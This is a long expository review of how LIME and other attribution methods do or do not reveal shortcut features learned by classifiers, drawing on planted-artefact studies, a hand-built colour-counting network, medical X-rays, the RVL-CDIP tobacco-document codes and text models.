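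A network can also use the absence of an artefact. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network might use only the top edge and treat a missing watermark there as evidence for the second class. The correct explanation for a photograph with a watermark at the bottom would then be the top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area that any of the artefacts could have changed as correct.

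They planted five kinds of artefact in photographs of easily confused birds:

| Artefact | What changes | Where it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine detail disappears | Everything outside a central circle |
| Brightness | The image darkens, most of all in the middle | A central circle |
| Hue | Colours shift one way and then the other from top to bottom | A vertical stripe |
| Pixel noise | Some pixels take random colours | A vertical stripe |
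| Watermark | The letters "IMG" and four random digits appear | A random place within a rectangle |

The watermark is the only signal that someone could cut out of the picture. Blur, brightness and hue are properties of whatever the area shows, like the tint in the sepia example, but they affect only part of the image.

### How LIME scored

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, a standard 34-layer image classifier, from scratch. They trained each on a randomly chosen pair of similar species, with a randomly chosen type of artefact and r = 0.5. About 70 percent of the networks exceeded 95 percent test accuracy, and the researchers explained the predictions of those networks with five attribution methods. For LIME, they used the package's default settings, including Quickshift segments, and gave each pixel the absolute value of its segment's weight.

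Their measure is the share of attribution that falls inside the affected area:

share = (sum of |score| over pixels in the area) / (sum of |score| over all pixels)

The networks relied almost entirely on the artefact, so a correct explanation should score close to 100 percent whatever the size of the area. The baseline is the area's share of the image, which is what a map of random values would score on average.

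| | Area's share of the image | Share of attribution | Score of an average pixel inside, relative to one outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all artefacts | 40% | 69% | 3.3 |
| LIME, all artefacts | 40% | 49% | 1.4 |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% | 2.8 |
| All five methods, blur | 36% | 45% | 1.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two averages before it. LIME scored lowest of the five methods. It gave pixels inside the area only about 1.4 times the score of pixels outside, although the pixels outside were almost irrelevant to the prediction. SHAP did best, but the variant tested uses gradients to score individual pixels and doesn't depend on segments. The comparison therefore doesn't test Kernel SHAP, which would use the same segments as LIME.

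Zhou and colleagues blame the segmentation for LIME's result. Quickshift's colour-based segments tend to follow the outlines of birds and branches, but the edge of a blurred or darkened circle can cut through those segments. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score.

Segmentation may not be the only cause. About half of the test photographs were clean, and for these the network had to detect that no artefact was present. LIME can't easily identify this absence as evidence, because covering a patch of a clean photograph never adds a watermark. If the output stays the same on every masked sample, LIME's weights are zero apart from noise.

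In the blurred photographs, a patch may still count as blurred after LIME has switched it off, because LIME's default fill is the segment's mean colour, which has no fine detail either. Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas predict low weights whenever a segment resembles its fill. The blur results fit that prediction, but they pool all five methods, so they can't confirm it for LIME.

The measure also somewhat disadvantages LIME because it adds up the absolute weights of all the segments, including dozens of small ones that may be mostly sampling noise, whereas users usually see only the top five. The explanation a user sees might therefore be clearer than 49 percent suggests, but it would still be hard to interpret when the segments cut across the artefact.

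Zhou and colleagues expected visibility to matter for LIME because the segmentation could miss a faint artefact. They trained another 100 networks with artefacts of different strength, such as watermarks with letters 7 to 15 pixels high, while keeping the affected area the same. SHAP generally gave more attribution to the more visible artefacts, but LIME's scores stayed roughly constant.

A further experiment varied how much the networks needed the artefact. As r rises from 0.5 to 1, the bird becomes useful again and the artefact's fair share of the credit can fall. Zhou and colleagues define fair credit with Shapley values, here applied to accuracy instead of to a single prediction. If a is the accuracy that a network can reach with a given set of features, the artefact M and the original photograph O get

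v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(M)]

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M and O) are both 1, a(nothing) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. Dividing v(M) by the sum of the two values gives the artefact a share of at least 1.5 − r. This minimum is 100 percent at r = 0.5, 70 percent at r = 0.8 and 50 percent at r = 1. Over 120 networks, the paper reports that attributions followed this pattern only for the watermark, and only with SHAP and the plain gradient. With the other artefacts, attributions hardly changed as r rose, so a user could not have inferred from them whether a network had to use the artefact or merely could.

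Label reassignment also works for text. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which assigns each word a weight, was more than 97 percent accurate. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, so the attention weights were barely better than random as an explanation. The researchers didn't run LIME on these reviews, but it should probably do better because each article is a word it can remove.

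### A network with weights set by hand

Label reassignment guarantees that an accurate network uses something inside the affected area, but not that it uses all of it. A small example in *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trained network can ignore part of a planted signal. The network was trained on just two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both correctly. When shown the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but did no better than chance on the central ones. Scoring explanations on whether they mark both objects would therefore penalise a correct explanation that marks only the edge object. The share of attribution avoids this mistake because it accepts scores anywhere in the affected area, but for the same reason it can't show whether a map has found the part the network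 uses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a network without training it. Its input is a picture with four patches on a dark grey background. The patches are triangles, squares or circles, each with its own colour, and a coin flip decides for every pixel in a patch whether it has the patch's colour or the background's. The network counts the pixels of each colour and names the most common one. To detect a target colour (R, G, B) in a pixel (r, g, b), it computes

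C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if that colour value matches exactly and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. C is 1 for an exact match and 0 for every other colour. Because the researchers chose all the weights, they know that every pixel in one of the four colours matters equally and that background pixels don't matter.

They compared attribution maps with this known answer using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the extent to which the relevant pixels get a high score. They ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms:

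- With Felzenszwalb, an older algorithm that merges similar regions, LIME scored below 0.5.
- With Quickshift, the default, it scored between 0.5 and 0.6.
- With SAM (Segment Anything Model), a large neural network trained to outline objects, it scored above 0.6.

Even an outline that followed every patch exactly would have an F1 score of at most about 0.67, because about half the pixels in each patch are background-coloured, which would limit precision to about 0.5. With SAM, LIME came close to this limit. The explained network was the same in all three cases, so the differences between the scores came from the segments.

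Even with Quickshift, LIME had the highest F1 score of the eight methods that Zhang and colleagues ranked, but it came last of five in the bird experiments. Differences between the tasks explain much of this contrast. In the hand-built test, the signal sits in patches of distinctive colour, and Quickshift groups pixels by colour. In the bird photographs, most of the artefacts crossed the boundaries that a colour-based algorithm detects. LIME's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the segments fit the signal, which a user who doesn't know the signal can't check.

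SAM also produced tidier LIME maps for two networks trained on ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues judged these maps closer to human perception, but nobody knows what those networks rely on, so the tidier maps may not be more accurate. SAM outlines objects well because it was trained on their outlines, but there is no reason to expect it to outline the blurred part of a scene or a band of shifted colour.

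Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the tests that hide features and watch the output. They made the network respond unpredictably to any colour outside its design, much as a trained network may respond to images unlike its training data. One popular test, Insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in an order set by their scores. Its ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.02 with their true ranking, compared with 0.42 without the unpredictable responses. Integrated Gradients failed the 0.5 threshold with a pure black baseline and passed it with the true background as the baseline, a grey that people can hardly tell from black. LIME's fill value raises the same concern, because the mean colour of a speckled patch is also a colour that this network was not built to handle.

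### A visible tag and an invisible blur

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what signal to look for, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The artefact always appeared with one class, such as children before puberty in the hand X-rays.

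To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut network if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the artefact's class. They counted it as normal if fewer than 10 percent moved, whichever class and whichever of the three artefacts they tested. Because only the artefact changes, this directly tests whether it affects the network's decision. It doesn't show that the network ignores everything else, though, and the labels still matched the original images.

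They tested four attribution methods, all based on gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They didn't test LIME. Three measures compare the resulting maps by visual similarity, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

- The known-signal measure compares a shortcut network's map for an image with the artefact to an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high score is good.
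- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a shortcut network and a normal network for an image without the artefact. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the artefact. A high score is again bad, because the normal network ignores the artefact.

The known-signal scores were between 0.47 and 0.88 for the tag and between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur. The maps usually showed the visible tag but not the blur. However, the paper's appendix also gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays, in what appears to be the same comparison under another name, and the two sets of scores are inconsistent. The networks may also have kept using the bones or the dog, in which case a map that marked them was not entirely wrong.

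The false-alarm scores for the tag ranged from 0.45 to 0.73. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal networks' maps directly with the ideal map of the tag and found similarities of 0.41 to 0.81, so the maps often marked a tag that the networks ignored.

The researchers conclude that the maps give no warning if the user has only images without the artefact. But for three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern scores with the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Interpreting these scores would require knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

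The measures differ in how far their results apply to LIME. The cause-for-concern result applies most clearly, because no masked sample of an untagged X-ray contains a tag. If a shortcut network and a normal network agree on all those samples, LIME gives them the same explanation. False alarms should be rarer with LIME than with gradients, since covering a tag that the network ignores doesn't change the output. The appendix has some indirect evidence on the known-signal measure. Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on the images and found that the tag became its own segment in only 25 percent of the examples, and that segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. LIME can still give weight to a larger segment that contains the tag, but the user then sees the letters together with the part of the image around them.

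### Two hundred users, told and not told

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible artefacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

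| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that clearly rejected the shortcut network knew about the artefacts and saw TCAV scores, which can identify the artefact by name. Among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was the same whether or not they had been told what to look for.

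The maps did make uninformed participants hesitate about the shortcut network, but didn't lead them to reject it. Those who saw the maps gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the paper marks this difference as statistically significant. LIME's highlighted patches also show where a feature is but not what it is, so a similar result would not be surprising, though the study provides no direct evidence about LIME.

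### What a trained judge can see in the same kind of map

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to that study. Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell from single explanations whether each of the remaining 60 networks used the artefact. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5.

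The images were computer-generated shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes collections. The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table shows the scores for Integrated Gradients, the only attribution method in the study. "Unaffected images" are images from another class without the artefact.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
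|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign that a person could use in the 3dshapes maps for unaffected images, yet the classifier could identify shortcut networks from those maps almost without error. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a network responds even to images unrelated to the shortcut.

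Cardozo and colleagues also show that the visual-similarity scores are hard to interpret. They created ideal heatmaps that marked the artefact and others of pure noise. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, while their own score was 0.82 and 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the known-signal measure evidently depends heavily on the images and their scaling.

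The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because "unknown signal" means something different in each. Uninformed participants in the user study had never seen a shortcut network, whereas the classifier had learned from 70 of them, all with the same artefact as the networks in the test. An engineer who had 70 labelled networks with the right artefact would already know what to look for. The classifier's scores therefore show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but people in the user study failed to extract it.

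This doesn't conflict with the argument that LIME can't distinguish two models with the same outputs on every masked sample. That argument covers any two such models, while Cardozo and colleagues compared trained networks that apparently differed in many small ways. LIME explanations might contain similar traces, though none of these studies tested this. They can hold much less detail, since LIME gives one number per segment instead of one per pixel.

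### What planting cannot show

Planted cues, such as a strip of random pixels in a photograph of a tern, are artificial. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the problems they found may be less severe with natural data, but argue that real data sets do contain such flaws, for instance when only one of two hospitals stamps its images. Reassigning labels at r = 0.5 is also unnatural because it makes the artefact the only useful cue, whereas real data usually contain legitimate cues as well as shortcuts. An explanation that marks both the bird and the watermark would therefore be wrong in the experiment but could be right for a model trained on natural data.

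The networks were also small and dealt almost entirely with images. They include ResNets with 34 and 50 layers, a six-layer network for X-rays and a hand-built colour counter. Zhang and colleagues produced LIME maps for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but had no known correct answer to compare them with. The argument about masked samples holds for a model of any size, but the 49 percent figure comes from one kind of network with one set of default settings, and there is no basis for applying it to current models.

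All the attribution scores treat the correct answer as an area of the image, which is their most important limit for studying missed signals. Zhou and colleagues required every artefact to be local, because if an artefact changes the whole image, any map puts 100 percent of its attribution in the right place. Their measure would give LIME a perfect score on a sepia photograph classified as "retro", even if LIME outlined the sky as the main reason.

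Local artefacts cause a milder version of the same problem. In the hand-built test, a map that marks the winning patch scores well, but that patch has both a colour and a shape: it might be a red triangle, for example. The network counts colours and ignores shapes, yet the map would fit a network that does the opposite equally well. Likewise, a map that covered exactly the blurred surroundings of a tern would score 100 percent, but a user who saw it would probably conclude that the network recognises the water rather than the blur.

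## Shortcuts in real data that LIME hid or revealed

Researchers who plant a signal know where to look for it, but shortcuts in real data tend to be found only after many people have trained models on the data. The best-documented shortcut that ordinary LIME missed is in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that most researchers use to compare document classifiers. The classifiers sort the pages into 16 types, such as invoice, letter and memo.

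### The codes on the tobacco papers

The pages come from an archive that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. During the proceedings, the parties stamped an identification code, such as 2001211221, on almost every page. The code is not meant to indicate the type of document, but documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, possibly because they were in the same files when the parties stamped them.

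In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found codes on 92 percent of a sample of 11,200 pages. On pages labelled "handwritten", about 99.9 percent of the codes begin with a 5. They trained a classifier only on the codes' position, size, format and digits, and it identified the right type for 69.2 percent of the test pages, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. A classifier given only the file name, which contains the same number, reached 68.8 percent.

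A model may not use every cue available to it, so Larson and Leach also tested trained models on pages where they had painted white over every code they could detect. The table gives the percentage of test pages that some of these models classified correctly.

| Model | What it takes as input | Codes present | Codes erased from test pages | Codes erased from training and test pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
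| ResNet-50 | Page image | 90.9 | 87.7 | 90.2 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, its position and the page image | 94.8 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| Donut | Page image | 95.2 | 84.2 | not retrained |
| CLIP | Page image | 43.7 | 44.1 | not trained on RVL-CDIP |

Donut lost 11 points, far more than the seven image classifiers that Larson and Leach trained themselves, which lost between 3.1 and 4.8. CLIP serves as a control because it matches images to the names of the types without any training on this collection. It did slightly better on the altered pages, so erasing the codes evidently didn't make the pages inherently harder to classify. The trained models had learned to use the codes, although most did almost as well after being retrained without the codes.

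The loss of accuracy is only a lower bound on how many predictions depend on the codes. ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points, so at least 1,280 of the 40,000 test predictions changed. More may have changed, because a change from one wrong type to another doesn't affect accuracy, and a change from wrong to right cancels out a change from right to wrong.

Larson and Leach also found that the codes matter most on pages with doubtful labels. They had reviewed every label and found 3,553 test pages where it was doubtful because the page fitted none of the types, fitted several, or left the reviewers unsure. Erasing the codes lowered the image classifiers' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on those pages, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The models apparently use the code mainly to reproduce a label that the contents of the page don't support. On a clear-cut invoice, an explanation that leaves out the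 code may well be correct, so an engineer who looked only at typical pages could easily miss the problem.

Explanation methods had pointed to the codes before this audit. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, compared nine methods on ten document classifiers and judged only two relatively faithful: Occlusion, which covers small areas of the page in turn, and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They concluded that between 25 and 50 percent of the predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features, and they named the identification codes as a bias of the collection. The percentages cover irrelevant features in general, not just the codes.

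Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) report in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that Saifullah and colleagues found that standard LIME could not reveal the codes, because the areas it masks are too large for such a small mark.

### Text boxes instead of coloured patches

Telnoff and colleagues tested whether LIME would show the codes if it divided the page differently. They trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set of 320,000 pages and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three types that it often confused. They masked regions by turning them black, and fitted a linear surrogate with no penalty and no limit on the number of terms.

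Telnoff and colleagues tried two colour-based segmentations, LIME's usual Quickshift and SLIC, which produces more compact segments. They also used a character-recognition program to draw a box around each piece of text, and treated each box as an interpretable feature. Finally, they tried a plain grid, and combinations in which a grid covered the area outside the text boxes.

They compared the segmentations on four measures. Consistency is the average rank correlation between the explanations from repeated runs, so 1 means every run ranked the regions in the same order. R² measures local fidelity. Insertion restores masked regions from the highest weight to the lowest, and deletion masks them in the same order. Both are scored by the area under the curve of the model's score during this process. A good explanation should have a high insertion value and a low deletion value.

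| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
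| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did better than both colour-based methods on all four measures. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this largely to regions that match the structure of a document, but their table suggests that the number of regions matters too. The most consistent explanations came from a grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowered consistency to 0.615, well below SLIC. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of samples, which by itself makes the results more stable. Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency fell as the number of regions rose, as expected.

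The insertion scores are also hard to compare because the tests start from different images. When only the text boxes are features, LIME never masks the blank paper around them, so the test starts from a page with its text blacked out. With Quickshift or SLIC, it starts from a completely black page. Treating the rest of the page as one additional region lowers the score from 0.764 to 0.179, even with the same text boxes. A comparison that depends so much on the blank parts of the page can't be a clean test of whether the explanation found the right text.

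The deletion score is no better as a guide. Quickshift's 0.073 is the second-lowest value in the table, even though its explanations are the least consistent and have the worst insertion score. A network trained on white pages may lose confidence when black patches appear, whichever part of the page they cover. Text boxes raised R² considerably, to 0.557, but that still leaves 44 percent of the variation in the output to interactions between regions.

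### Where the code came in the ranking

The more direct evidence comes from 60 pages on which Telnoff and colleagues located the code by hand in both kinds of explanation. With text boxes, the code had the highest weight on 15 pages. With SLIC segments, it ranked in the top five on only five of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. Users typically see five segments, so the code would have been missing from the explanations they saw for those ten pages. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to large segments that diluted the code.

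However, they selected the 15 pages because the text-box explanation had ranked the code first, so the comparison was certain to favor text boxes. They don't report how SLIC ranked the code on the other 45 pages, and it may have done better than text boxes on some. A fairer test would erase the code from every page, keep the pages where this changed the output, and then compare the explanations on those pages.

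Such a test would also show whether the 15 first-place rankings were correct. Covering a code with black leaves a black bar at the edge of the page, and the network might respond to the bar instead of the missing code. Larson and Leach's white paint avoids most of this risk because it looks like blank paper. Their ResNet-50, trained on nearly the same pages, lost accuracy after they painted over the codes, so the network in this study probably used the codes too, though not necessarily on these 15 pages.

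Ranks are also slightly unfair to SLIC. It sometimes splits a code across several segments, so each gets only part of the credit, while a text box keeps the code whole. A rank of 39 is also a better result among hundreds of segments than among 50.

None of this explains the result on the ten pages, where the code fell from first place to far down the list when the segments changed but the network, page and prediction did not. At least one of the two explanations must misrepresent how much the code matters, and a user with only one of them could not tell whether it was misleading. How often this happens is much less certain, because the study covers one network and three of the 16 types. Larson and Leach found label errors in 14 to 17 percent of invoices, budgets and forms, compared with 10.5 percent overall. If networks use the codes mostly where labels are doubtful, reliance on the codes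 is probably more common in these three types than in the whole collection.

Text boxes have the advantage that people can choose them without knowing about the codes. Words and numbers are an obvious way to divide a document, and a reader who sees a stamped serial number ranked first will understand at once that something is wrong. The highlighted box doesn't show whether the network uses the stamp's first digit, typeface or position, but the difference hardly matters for detecting a shortcut, because all of these would be shortcuts.

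### Malaria parasites and the colour of a mole

SLIC hid the codes, but it did very well on the blood cells studied by Schallner and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood smears, with 96.4 percent accuracy on test images. They took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 images that the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between the marked area and the segment that LIME ranked as most important, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover.

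| Segmentation | Mean overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

SLIC's success here makes sense if the parasite is a compact, stained spot whose colour differs from the rest of the cell. A stamped code, by contrast, consists of thin black strokes on white paper, much like the other text on the page. Schallner and colleagues warn that Compact-Watershed might do worse on large, uneven features, and recommend choosing the segmentation separately for each application.

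Most of Quickshift's disadvantage disappeared after tuning, so the default settings matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm. But the researchers tuned every method except the default to maximise overlap with the human markings. This is risky as a general procedure, because a network may use something that people wouldn't mark. On the tobacco papers, such tuning would favour segments that highlight the body of an invoice instead of the code.

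Schallner and colleagues planned a second case, on stress in tobacco plants. They abandoned it because the network, trained on a collection of 700 photographs with only 81 stressed plants, classified 50 percent of the test images correctly.

Even when a segment fits an object perfectly, switching it off doesn't show which property of the object matters. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) present *LIMEcraft*, a version of LIME that lets users outline an area by hand and then edit it. In their example, a network classified a photograph of a mole as a melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole) with a probability of 54.79 percent. When they changed the colour of the outlined mole, the network switched to a benign keratosis-like growth with a probability of 99.80 percent. Switching the mole off could not have shown this effect of colour, because it removes colour, shape and texture together. The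 example is a single photograph and the network was only 64.6 percent accurate, so it is weak evidence about skin classifiers in general. Colour may also be legitimate evidence about a mole, in which case LIME would have missed a valid signal rather than a shortcut.

### Header words in a newsgroup

The best-known shortcut that LIME revealed is in the paper that introduced the method. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using messages from online discussion groups. It was 94 percent accurate on posts it had not seen, but the important words in LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are header words unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Even without the headers, the classifier relied on the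 names of frequent posters.

LIME could expose this shortcut because the classifier's inputs were single words and LIME had a feature for each one, as in the recall test.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use such explanations. They trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words, then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The original classifier was right on 57.3 percent of the web pages and the second on 69.0 percent. On the newsgroup posts, the original was right on 94.0 percent and the second on 88.6 percent, so anyone choosing by the usual test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

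The participants were online workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation limited to six words, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 participants each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method of the recall test, and the posts were either picked at random or chosen so that their explanations covered as many important words as possible.

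Participants were good at picking the better classifier in all four versions of the experiment. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with the chosen posts than with random ones. The greedy method uses no surrogate, but it scores words as LIME does, and that seems to have been enough for many participants to notice the problem. The experiment didn't include people who saw the posts without explanations, so it can't show how many would have guessed correctly anyway.

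In another experiment, workers read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words that it should no longer use. Ten people each produced a new classifier in the first round, and two more rounds with five people per classifier led to 250 classifiers. When LIME explained posts chosen for their coverage, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, in just under 11 minutes total. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. This is strong evidence that LIME can help people repair a model, at least when the shortcut consists of words that look out of place to any reader.

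### Corner marks and hospital scanners

Some shortcuts in medical images are in a small part of the image, and others are spread over all of it. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Their 2,678 images came from eight sources. They ran LIME on every test image and combined the results into one heatmap for each network and class.

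For pneumonia and normal lungs, the LIME heatmaps highlighted the upper corners, where hospitals often print annotations. Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses the network's internal gradients, highlighted the same corners for all three classes. One such annotation, "AP Portable", marks images from a portable machine, which staff use for patients too ill to stand. Teixeira and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks used the annotation as a shortcut to the diagnosis. LIME worked here because the cue was printed in one place, where masking could remove it.

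Teixeira and colleagues then retrained the networks on images that showed only the lungs. The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The new heatmaps were mostly lung-shaped, which they take as a sign that the networks had become more reliable.

The lung shape is weak evidence, however, because the cropping almost guarantees it. The area outside the lungs was now uniform, and filling a uniform segment with its mean colour changes nothing. LIME would have produced a similar shape whether the network looked for signs of disease or recognised the source of the image from the contrast or grain of the lung tissue.

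Teixeira and colleagues had good reason to worry about the second possibility. They trained another set of networks to identify which database an image came from, and the F1 score was 0.93 for full images and 0.78 for the lungs alone. Even with the lungs alone, the score was 0.91 for one large database that supplied most of the normal lungs. The COVID-19 networks could therefore have used the source of an image, though these results don't prove that they did. They had evidently learned something about the disease as well, because they scored 0.74 on COVID-19 cases from databases that had supplied no such cases for training. The heatmaps don't help to distinguish signs of the disease from signs of the source.

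There is much stronger evidence that a hip X-ray model used acquisition cues, but it didn't come from LIME. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 X-rays from a New York hospital system. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model and 0.78 for detecting fractures.

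To find out where the 0.78 came from, they built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| How the test patients resemble each other | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Same distribution of age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

On the last test set, the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently detected fractures indirectly, using information in the image about the patient and the hospital. Matching by age and sex alone, which many researchers would consider careful, showed almost no sign of this.

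Badgeley and colleagues report no LIME explanations, so we can only infer what LIME would have shown. Their fracture model used averages over the whole radiograph, which they reduced to ten numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. LIME would probably miss the scanner's effect if it changes the grain or contrast everywhere, as it misses the sepia tint, but could find a mark that the scanner leaves at the edge of the image, as it did in the chest X-rays. The matched test sets reveal the model's reliance on the scanner in both cases, but they require records of the scanner and the other variables, and they don't show where in the image the cue is.

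A fracture model doesn't have to work this way. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to an Australian model that located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although the data had fewer recorded variables to match.

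## Text, tables, time series and prompts: where the signal hides

The hip X-ray model used information spread over the whole image, which no single segment could have isolated. Texts, tables, recordings and prompts also contain signals that their usual features can't isolate, but these signals differ with the type of data. For example, deleting words from a text doesn't reorder them, and knowing which range an income falls in doesn't tell you where in the range it lies.

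### Words without their order

LIME explains a text by deleting words, so it never tests a different order. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the resulting weights for simple models. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains all of p particular words and 0 otherwise. For a long review and a wide kernel, their formulas give each of the p words a weight of about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

and every other word a weight close to zero. That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three.

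LIME's word weights don't depend on whether the classifier uses word order. One classifier might look for the exact phrase "not good", and another for both words anywhere in the review. If the review contains each word once, in the phrase "not good", deleting other words can't separate or reorder them. The two classifiers therefore agree on every masked sample, and both explanations give each word a weight of 0.5. But only the second classifier would respond to "good food, not expensive".

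Negation has an odder effect. Suppose "good" adds 1 to a classifier's score, but subtracts 1 if the review also contains "not". For a review with both words, the same formulas give "not" a weight of −1 and "good" a weight of 0. The classifier does use "good", and "not" has no effect on its own, so a review that says "not expensive" wouldn't be marked down. But a reader who saw only the weights would conclude that the classifier ignores "good" and penalises "not".

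Mardaoui and Garreau tested their theory on a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review of 35 distinct words. As predicted, these three words got high weights and the others got almost none. But the weights don't show that either condition is enough on its own. Deleting "about" from this review doesn't change the model's output, because "food" is still there.

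LIME can't give a weight to a word that is missing from the text it is explaining, just as it can't give one to a watermark that is missing from a clean photograph. If a spam filter is less likely to block messages that mention an order number, the explanation of a blocked message without one can't show that its absence mattered. Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis covers only models that work from word counts, but this limit applies to any text model.

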